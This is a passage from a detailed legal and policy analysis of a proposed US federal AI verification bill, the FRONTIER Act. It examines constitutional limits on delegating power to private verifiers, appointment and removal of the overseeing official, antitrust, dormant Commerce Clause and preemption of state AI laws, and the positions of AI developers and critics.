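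This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for giving the executive branch too much discretion in only two cases, both in 1935. It has upheld a power to set "fair and equitable" prices, and in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) it upheld a duty to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

The FRONTIER Act is more specific than either. It defines catastrophic risk by number of victims and amount of damage, lists the subjects that a frontier AI framework must cover, and requires a model's benefits to outweigh its risks. The balancing test leaves a lot open, including whose benefits count, but so does the "fair and equitable" standard. The Court expects more guidance when an agency gets more power, so Congress should be more precise if it later lets the Under Secretary block releases.

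The Under Secretary would have more trouble defending particular rules, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

For example, the Under Secretary might issue a rule that a model's benefits count only if people couldn't already get them from another model. A developer could object that the bill says "anticipated benefits" without any such limit. The Under Secretary's technical expertise might persuade the judge, but the judge wouldn't have to defer to it. If the developer won, every IVO that had used the rule might have to redo its assessments.

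Congress can prevent many of these disputes by explicitly giving the agency the choice. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can do this, within limits that the courts enforce. The FRONTIER Act already directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments. It doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary define "anticipated benefits" or decide how confident a verifier must be, but Congress could grant both powers by adding one sentence.

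A vague grant of power wouldn't support every rule. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. If an Under Secretary used the rules on frameworks to make developers get approval before each release, a court would probably strike down the requirement, since the bill leaves release decisions to the developers.

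### Appointing and removing the Under Secretary

The Constitution also controls who may hold federal power. Under the Appointments Clause, the President chooses the most senior officers, called principal officers, and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under a principal officer. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. That appointment is valid only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

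That seems likely. The bill doesn't protect the Under Secretary from dismissal, so the Secretary could presumably fire that official at any time. The Secretary also makes the final decision on emergency orders. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a panel on preventive health care were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and review the panel's recommendations before they took effect.

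The bill is less clear about whether the Secretary can overrule the Under Secretary on licenses and redactions. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that certain patent judges had too much power for inferior officers because no superior could review their decisions. Those judges had some protection from dismissal, which the Under Secretary would lack. Still, Congress could remove the doubt by letting the Secretary review any of the Under Secretary's decisions. If it didn't, a court would probably add that power, as the Supreme Court did for the patent judges, instead of striking down the office.

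Congress could also require Senate confirmation, as it does for other under secretaries in the Commerce Department. This would settle the question of validity and let senators examine the person who would license the verifiers.

### No protected AI commission

Some people might prefer an expert board that the President can't control, and the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors, once looked like a model. The SEC could remove the board's members only for serious misconduct, and the SEC's own commissioners had similar protection from the President. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that combining these two layers of protection was unconstitutional. It struck down the board members' protection but left the rest of the board's structure in place.

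In June 2026 the Court went much further in *Trump v. Slaughter*, striking down the removal protection for FTC commissioners and overruling the 1935 case that had allowed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counted writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers that the President must control. On the same day it upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI commission would not have.

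Congress therefore probably can't give an AI regulator's leaders power over developers and also protect them from dismissal. The ruling left open whether the President may directly fire an inferior officer whom a department head appointed. That may matter little here, because the President could tell the Secretary to fire the Under Secretary, and could fire a Secretary who refused.

Procedures can still provide some independence. The Congressional Research Service suggests rules on how many members must take part in a decision or agree to it. A five-member commission might need four votes to revoke an IVO's license, which would make it harder for one party to punish a critical verifier. But waiting for four votes on an emergency order could be dangerous.

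Private verifiers are useful here because the President can't fire them. But a President could tell the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license, and the IVO would then have to challenge the decision under the general law on agency decisions. The bill should require written reasons for a revocation and let the IVO finish its current assessment unless it has acted dishonestly. The private nondelegation doctrine would prevent Congress from solving the problem by giving IVOs binding powers and less supervision.

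### When a verifier becomes part of the government

If an independent verification organization (IVO) were legally part of the government, its leaders might have to be appointed in the way the Constitution requires, and it would have to respect constitutional rights. The bill can't settle this by calling the IVO private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

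An ordinary IVO would fail this test. METR, for instance, existed before any licensing law and chooses its own leaders. A new public corporation that assigned verifiers to developers might pass if officials appointed most of its board. If Congress creates such a corporation, it should assume that the Appointments Clause applies and have the Secretary appoint the board members.

Some lawyers think *Lebron* is the wrong test for officers. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that anyone with a continuing position and significant federal power is an officer, even in a private organization. Otherwise, it says, the government could avoid constitutional limits by handing its powers to private companies. Duncan answers that the private nondelegation doctrine already prevents this. The Supreme Court Report lists a petition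 from Gulf Coast Racing asking the Court to decide the question as it applies to the horseracing Authority.

If the Court agreed with Cato, the lead assessor at an IVO that can veto releases could be an officer. The appointment would then be invalid unless the President, a court or a department head had made it. An assessor who only gives advice would have a good argument against being an officer, because advice is not significant power.

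A private body can also be a state actor for one task but not for another. Courts would probably treat an IVO's compulsory demand for records as government action, for the same reasons that the Fourth Amendment applied to the railroads' drug tests. They might not treat an IVO's opinion that a model is unsafe the same way. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that private nursing homes were not state actors when they decided to move patients to cheaper care, because those decisions rested on doctors' professional judgment. This was true even though the state paid most of the bills and changed its payments to match. An IVO would also use its own judgment, but the comparison is imperfect because it would apply a legal standard and a plan that the government had approved.

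### Stricter rules in some states

The federal limits on delegation don't bind state legislatures in the same way, but state constitutions have their own, and some are stricter. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court considered a private foundation that fought a cotton pest. The foundation could charge growers for the program and enter their land. The court struck down the arrangement after asking eight questions:

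- Does a public body meaningfully review the private body's actions?
- Do the people affected have a voice in its decisions?
- Does it only make rules, or does it also apply them to individuals?
- Does it have a financial or personal interest that conflicts with its public role?
- Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties?
- Is its power narrow in time, extent and subject?
- Does it have special qualifications?
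- Did the legislature give it adequate standards?

An IVO should do well on the questions about qualifications and crimes. The question about conflicting interests would be harder if developers chose and paid their own verifiers, as they would under most current bills.

Minnesota's licensing bill shows how the second question could matter, because it would let an IVO's new requirements take effect before the state had reviewed them. Developers could hardly complain, since the scheme is voluntary. But a company that passed would get protection against lawsuits, so a private body would be setting the standard that determines whether an injured person can recover damages, and that person would have had no say in it. If a similar bill passed in Texas, a court might well object. The simplest remedy is to delay the new requirements until the state approves them.

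In another Texas case, *FM Properties v. City of Austin* (2000), the state's supreme court struck down a law that let large landowners avoid a city's water pollution rules by adopting their own water quality plans. A law that exempted AI developers from other safety rules if they followed their own frameworks could raise a similar problem. Illinois avoids this problem because its framework adds duties without exempting the developer from any.

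California's courts are more flexible. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's supreme court considered an ordinance, proposed by voters in Alhambra, that would tie firefighters' pay to pay in Los Angeles. The court held that the ordinance would not unlawfully delegate power, because it would settle the basic policy itself and the pay formula contained its own safeguards. The court has been tougher when an industry controls who may compete. *State Board of Dry Cleaners v. Thrift-D-Lux Cleaners* (1953) rejected minimum prices set by a board made up mostly of dry cleaners. *Blumenthal v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1962) struck down a rule that people could become licensed opticians only after working for a licensed optician for five years, because existing opticians could keep out rivals by refusing to hire them.

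SB 813 should pass these tests easily, because a state agency designates the IVOs and nobody has to hire one. But a rule requiring new verifiers to work under an existing IVO first would have the same flaw as the law struck down in *Blumenthal*.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree on standards can also break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. States are immune from that law when they replace competition with regulation, but their licensing boards aren't automatically immune. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of practicing dentists told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The FTC sued, and in *North Carolina Dental v. FTC* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the board wasn't immune.

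A board controlled by active competitors can claim antitrust immunity only if the state has a clear policy of limiting competition in that area and officials actively supervise the board. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and have no stake in the market. It isn't enough that the supervisor could have objected. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Supreme Court refused immunity to several insurers that had set prices together and filed them with state regulators, who could reject the prices but often hardly looked at them.

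A board of existing IVOs that decided which new verifiers could enter the market would face the same antitrust problem as the dentists. IVOs in Minnesota might face it too if they agreed on common requirements and the state let those requirements take effect without review. A single IVO that sets its own requirements is at less risk, because the main antitrust ban applies only to agreements. California's working groups, which bring together engineers from competing AI companies, are safer if they only advise the agency and the agency makes its own decision.

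This immunity protects state programs, so it wouldn't help IVOs that a federal agency licenses. The FRONTIER Act contains no antitrust exemption, and courts rarely infer one unless a federal regulatory scheme clearly conflicts with antitrust law. IVOs would have good reasons to cooperate on some things, such as how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. But they could not safely agree on fees or divide up the developers among themselves. If the government assigned developers to IVOs at random, the IVOs wouldn't need to agree on who verifies which developer.

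Technical advice can also expose a verifier to liability. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a volunteer on an engineering society's committee, who worked for a company that made a safety device for boilers, helped prepare a letter in the society's name that cast doubt on a rival's device. Salespeople used the letter to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the letter or gained from it. An IVO that let a developer's engineer help judge a rival's safeguards could face a similar claim.

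A blanket antitrust exemption would protect collusion along with useful cooperation. Congress could instead have the Under Secretary convene the IVOs, publish the proposed tests for comment and decide which ones to adopt. Under a 2004 federal law, some standard-setting organizations can limit their antitrust damages to plaintiffs' actual losses, instead of three times that amount, by notifying the government of their work. Congress could extend the same treatment to technical work by licensed IVOs, while leaving agreements about prices and clients fully subject to antitrust law.

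## Whether states or Congress may set the rules

The Constitution's protection of trade between the states could stop a state from regulating AI developers, and so could a federal law that reserves the subject for the federal government. The constitutional protection still lets states regulate a great deal, but the FRONTIER Act could let them regulate much less, depending on how courts read the word "new".

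### What a state may do alone

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate trade. Courts infer that states may not unduly obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in very small pens, even though the ban mainly affected farmers in other states. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce almost none.

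After *Ross*, a company can still attack a state law on three grounds:

- **Discrimination.** A law that favors local businesses over outsiders almost always fails.
- **Excessive burden.** Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.
- **Control of outside business.** The farmers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control conduct elsewhere. The Court rejected that broad rule. But a state still can't directly regulate deals between outsiders that have no connection to it. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota law on drug prices for this reason.

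If a developer based in San Francisco challenged Illinois's yearly audit requirement, the law would not be discriminatory even if it covered no Illinois company, because it applies to any developer above the thresholds, wherever it is based. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court let Maryland ban oil producers from running gas stations, although every producer was from out of state. But Illinois would lose if it made developers hire an Illinois auditor. In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Court struck down a city's rule that milk had to come from a pasteurization plant within five miles.

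The burden is also modest. A hypothetical audit costing $5 million a year would take at most 1% of the revenue of any company the law covers. In *Ross*, five justices thought the farmers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, but the farmers still lost, partly because some justices thought judges could not weigh money against the welfare of pigs. Judges would find it at least as hard to weigh audit fees against a small chance of mass death.

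A developer would have a better case if two states made incompatible demands. Illinois once required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). A similar conflict would arise if one state made developers keep an auditor's working papers for five years and another made them destroy the papers after one. Requiring a developer to undergo similar audits in two states would waste money but would probably be constitutional.

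Models that the developer never releases are the hardest case. Illinois could argue that the audit is a condition of doing business there and that an escaped model could harm people in Illinois. The developer would answer that Illinois was regulating research in California. The state's position is strongest if the law covers only companies that offer models in Illinois and the audit examines a safety framework that applies to all of their models.

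### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and it takes three main forms:

- **Express preemption.** Congress states which state laws it displaces. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airline deregulation, when Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes.
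- **Field preemption.** Congress regulates a subject so completely that it leaves no room for the states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court found that Congress had done this with the registration of foreign citizens.
- **Conflict preemption.** A company can't obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

All three need a federal law, such as a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized, and the President's preferences don't count as one. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his instruction didn't bind Texas, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that power.

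In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The order does not itself preempt any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) points out. It directs federal agencies to take steps that could lead to lawsuits, new guidance and conditions on federal money. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* says the order encourages agencies to explore withholding funds from states with "onerous" rules. Losing money might persuade a state to repeal a law, but the law would stay valid until the state repealed it. An agency would also need authority from Congress to attach such a condition.

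### The lawsuits that followed

On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws. It can challenge a law for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, for being overridden by existing federal regulations, or for being otherwise illegal, according to the memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that this list was still overdue when the Justice Department joined its first case against a state AI law in April.

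The case concerned a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The developer xAI sued on April 9. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law reached any system affecting even one Coloradan, wherever the developer built it, and that the law's burdens failed the *Pike* test. An opponent of state audits would probably use the same two Commerce Clause arguments.

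The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* describes a different approach by the federal government, which claimed that Colorado's law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional racial and other disparities. That argument would not work against a law on catastrophic risk.

On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law against xAI. xAI and the state's attorney general had agreed to the pause, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026), although some headlines said a court had blocked the law. On May 14 Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in 2027. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but the state was already rethinking the law and had delayed it once. The administration's July proposal targeting state AI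 laws still singled out the repealed Colorado rules, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. After xAI sued in July, the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the ban went further than federal law and warning about a patchwork of state rules. The department didn't explicitly ask the judge to block the ban, according to Gil's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (2026). On September 4 the judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

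Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on whether a state AI law unlawfully burdens interstate trade. The department does not appear to have sued over Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A second task force, announced in November, instead coordinates the department's own enforcement in cases involving AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

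### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers

Congress could do what the order can't. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text says that no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- **Transparency.** What developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their policies and test results.
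- **Outside verification.** Audits, assessments and certification related to catastrophic risk, including any duty to give a verifier access to a model or records.
- **Incident reporting.** Reports to government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

The clause protects every AI developer, including those with few duties under the rest of the bill. One example is the company described earlier, which has spent $12 billion on frontier AI but has no revenue. Federal law wouldn't require it to hire a verifier, and section 9 would stop a state from requiring it to do so.

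States might have more freedom over smaller models. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a state could argue that an audit of a dangerous biology model below the computing threshold falls outside the first two subjects. A developer would reply that section 9 refers to "an AI model", not a frontier model. The third subject isn't expressly limited to catastrophes, so it might stop a state from requiring a chatbot company to report incidents in which the chatbot encouraged adults to harm themselves.

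A state might object that Congress is giving orders to its legislature. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't forbid states to legalize sports betting. But the Court distinguished that ban from laws that give private companies a federal right to be free of state regulation. Section 9 appears to give such a right, so it would probably survive this objection, although "no developer shall be subject to" would be safer wording than "no State may adopt".

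### Two meanings of "new"

The bill doesn't define "new". The word could mean later in time, which would freeze state rules as they stood when the federal law passed. It could also mean additional to federal law, which would stop states from enforcing any duty beyond the federal ones, even under older state laws.

Suppose again that the President signed the bill on March 1, 2027:

| State law | "New" means later | "New" means additional |
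|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Survives | Loses any disclosure or reporting duty that goes beyond federal law |
| New York RAISE Act | Survives | Loses the same kinds of duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Uncertain, because the audits start after the federal law | Mostly displaced, though an identical audit duty might survive |
| California SB 813 | Survives | Survives |

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both would therefore predate the federal law. Illinois's SB 315 is harder to date. It became law on July 6, 2026, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists January 1, 2028, as the start date for its frameworks, audits and incident reports. Illinois would say that the obligation dates from 2026, while a developer would say that it is new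 in 2028 because that is when it first applies.

Under the other meaning, a state duty remains in force only if it matches a federal one. For example, California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $400 million in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act doesn't, because the company's spending is below $1 billion. California's duty would therefore be additional, and the company would no longer need a framework under either law. For larger companies, the Illinois audit requirement might remain in force because it is close to the federal compliance audit, but the duty to send the full report to the state's emergency management agency probably wouldn't.

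SB 813 is safe either way because it doesn't require developers to do anything. California's registry of auditors doesn't regulate developers either, only auditors. But if the state refused to register a federally licensed IVO, the IVO could rely on *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that Florida couldn't stop a federally registered patent agent from doing patent work without a state license to practice law.

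The ordinary meaning of "new" favors the states. Congress can also say so when it wants to displace state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, as it did in its law on medical devices. But the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. All three already existed when the sponsors introduced the bill, so if "new" covered only later laws, the clause would fail to displace at least two of them. A court that focused on the text would probably let SB 53 and RAISE stand, but that is uncertain. Congress could settle this by setting a cutoff date or naming the laws it wants to displace.

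### What the exceptions leave to the states

Section 9 preserves four kinds of state law. The broadest exception is for general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include negligence and consumer protection law. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their laws against unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that it marketed its products as safe while rushing safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The exception appears to protect such lawsuits, which could lead to outside verification if a company agrees to hire an independent assessor as part of a settlement.

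States could also regulate the businesses that use AI, as long as they imposed no duties on developers in building, testing or releasing models. For example, a state could require a hospital to get an independent check of its diagnostic system. The third exception covers laws that protect minors.

The last exception, for the government's own purchases, may be the most useful for verification. California could buy AI systems only from developers that a designated IVO had assessed. That would create some demand for the verifiers it plans to designate under SB 813, without requiring anything of developers that don't want to sell to the state.

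The list of exceptions doesn't include whistleblower protection, but an exception is probably unnecessary. Illinois will require large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels and ban retaliation, and neither rule is about disclosure by the developer, outside audits or reports to government. The Illinois protections matter because the July bill doesn't ban retaliation itself.

### The June draft

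The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the July bill, would have displaced more state laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft targeted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model and defined development as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. It would probably have displaced a state law requiring developers to test models for racial bias before release, but the July bill would not, because such a law doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

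The draft was narrower in two other ways. It left states free to regulate after deployment, so a state duty to report an accident with a released model would have been more likely to survive. Its preemption and the federal rules on transparency and verification would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July bill has no expiry date. A three-year limit would force Congress to check whether the federal system worked before excluding the states for longer, though developers would be less certain about the rules.

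### One national rule or several

The practical case for a single audit is strong. A developer usually offers much the same models in every state, so a second audit of the same safeguards adds less than the first. Verifiers are also scarce, and requiring a separate team in each of ten states would take ten times as many people. Each extra team would add another possible source of leaks.

The case for letting states experiment is that nobody yet knows how to write a good verification law. Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's experience can give federal policymakers evidence, and note that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

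States can't cleanly test whether verification prevents catastrophes. If an Illinois audit makes a developer fix its model, people in Ohio benefit too, so comparing the two states wouldn't show whether the audit helped. States can still learn how to run audits well, but Congress could probably learn most of this from two or three state programs, and fifty would add little.

The timing of section 9 is a more immediate problem. The section has no delayed start, so it would apply on the day the President signed the bill, but developers would have a year from then to publish frameworks under federal law. If "new" means additional, every state framework duty would exceed federal law during that year, because the federal duty wouldn't have started. On that reading, if the bill were signed in March 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its duty immediately, and no federal duty would replace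 it until March 2028.

The federal compliance audits would start only about two months after the Illinois ones were due, but the gap for adequacy assessments could be much longer. Those assessments depend on the Under Secretary licensing an IVO, which might never happen, and section 9 would meanwhile stop states from requiring their own. States would face a similar gap if a court held that the federal duty to publish audit results violated the First Amendment but left section 9 in force.

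Congress could avoid both gaps by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect for a given developer. For adequacy assessments, that would be the day the developer retained a licensed IVO. The state duty should revive if a court struck down the federal one or the developer lost its IVO.

### Floors, recognition and state enforcement

Congress could set a minimum standard and let states be stricter, as the outline that Rep. Lori Trahan released in November would do. This would protect SB 315 and let states experiment further, but developers could still face many different audits. The Clean Air Act offers a compromise. California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver to set stricter car emission standards, and other states may copy California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. This arrangement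 is vulnerable because it depends on waivers, and Congress and the President canceled three of California's in 2025. An AI law could allow one stricter state standard without requiring a waiver.

A federal floor should also expressly authorize stricter state laws. Congress can permit states to burden interstate trade in ways the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Prudential v. Benjamin* (1946), a case about state taxes on insurance companies.

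Under mutual recognition, a developer that passed an audit in one state would not need another elsewhere. SB 813 already requires California's agency to accept work done for substantially similar requirements. But developers could then choose the most lenient state. The European Union uses mutual recognition for medical devices, and a certificate from TÜV Rheinland helped the implant maker PIP sell across the EU. States should therefore recognize only audits that meet a common minimum standard, including rules on who chooses the auditor.

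State attorneys general could also enforce a single federal standard. The FRONTIER Act lets those who opt in receive reports and sue for penalties. Because participation is voluntary, the bill avoids conflict with *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress can't force state officers to carry out a federal program. Some attorneys general seem interested, since a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress in September for a comprehensive framework on AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

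This arrangement gives developers one set of rules and makes it harder for an administration friendly to them to excuse their violations. But state enforcement can't help if federal officials never set up the verification system. Congress could let participating attorneys general sue an Under Secretary who misses the 180-day deadline for the licensing rules or leaves a qualified applicant waiting for a license.

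## Who wants mandatory verification, who opposes it and why

Few people in this debate object to outside checks in principle. The disagreement is over who should do the checking, whether states may require more than Congress does, and whether a bad result should block a release. Most participants also have money, power or a favored idea at stake.

### What the large developers want

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after agents running on its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to make the law stricter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On September 9, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

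OpenAI then backed the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill, but its support matters because the adequacy assessment is the bill's most demanding routine duty.

In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI accepts audits, incident reports and legal liability in exchange for Congress displacing state laws on frontier safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks this could be a good deal if the details are right. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including the audits, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not state.

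Anthropic has moved further toward supporting state regulation. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers regularly engage independent evaluators, and accepted "surgical" preemption of state laws that covered the same safety functions as a federal law. By November 30, Amodei wanted federal law to set only a minimum that states could exceed. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training or deployment in some cases, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm.

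Both companies supported the compulsory audits in Illinois, while the rest of the tech lobby fiercely opposed them (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, 2026). The Daily Herald reports that legislators amended the bill to answer concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

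Other large companies are less enthusiastic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia often urge President Trump to regulate lightly. They and Elon Musk stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

In September Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Companies sometimes ask for regulation they can afford. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its rivals fought the law, partly because its limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win customers.

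AI developers have several reasons of their own. One is that a company selling the same models everywhere would rather satisfy one regulator than fifty. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026) describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. This explains how OpenAI can support state laws while asking Congress to replace them.

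A statute can also be more predictable than ad hoc executive action. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure has faults, but it would normally give a developer notice and a chance to respond.

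Legal protection is a weaker motive here than it was for early supporters of SB 813, because the FRONTIER Act does not protect developers from lawsuits and OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket safe harbors.

Established developers may favor mandatory verification out of self-interest, because compliance could cost their rivals more. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals for California could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it was fighting state rules. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote to Governor Newsom. Kimura acknowledged, however, that a company can benefit from a rule and also be right that the public needs it.

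### Whether the FRONTIER Act would protect incumbents

Some opponents allege regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The most prominent is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March and now co-chairs a White House technology council. In August he attacked a proposed AI regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses, and predicted that models would queue for approval while China caught up (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Sacks has interests too, since his firm owns stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups.

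A queue for approval is a fair concern about any law that requires approval before release, but the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement. The concern applies better to Amodei's November proposals and to a Senate bill that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar before the election. That bill would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe.

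Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules for labs with large legal teams let those labs write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this as a response to Amodei's plan. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds weaken this objection. A start-up that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have no duties, and only about five companies would need an IVO. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, whereas a company trying to burden smaller rivals would want them lowered.

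Among the companies the bill covers, the smaller ones would pay a larger share of their AI spending. Suppose a compliance audit costs $5 million a year and an IVO assessment $20 million. A company that barely qualifies for the middle tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, so its audit would cost 1.5% of that. A company that barely qualifies for the top tier spends about $3.3 billion, so the audit and assessment together would cost 0.75%. This would put the smaller company at a disadvantage, but probably not enough to keep a serious competitor out.

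A shortage of verifiers could be a bigger obstacle. The newsletter writer amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, accepts that the bill spares small labs but warns that having only a few licensed assessors could limit who can compete. The bill's deadlines support this warning, because a company that grew into the top tier might have only 90 days to retain an IVO, and its rivals might already have booked every qualified team.

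Developers who publish their models' weights have less to fear from the bill than some in the debate suggest. OpenAI warns against turning frontier safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name", but the bill's tiers depend on computing power and money, so publishing weights would not add any duties. Publishing might even reduce them, because a developer that gave away its best model might earn too little to leave the lowest tier.

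The bill therefore does little to protect large developers from competition. It is more vulnerable to another kind of capture, where the largest developers accept supervision and then weaken it. They would choose and pay their own IVOs, and the Under Secretary would depend on them for much of what the government knows about their models. The largest developers would also gain the most from displacing state laws, which mainly target them. Critics who want to prevent capture would do better to demand random assignment of verifiers than to oppose verification.

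### Trade groups, auditors and Fathom

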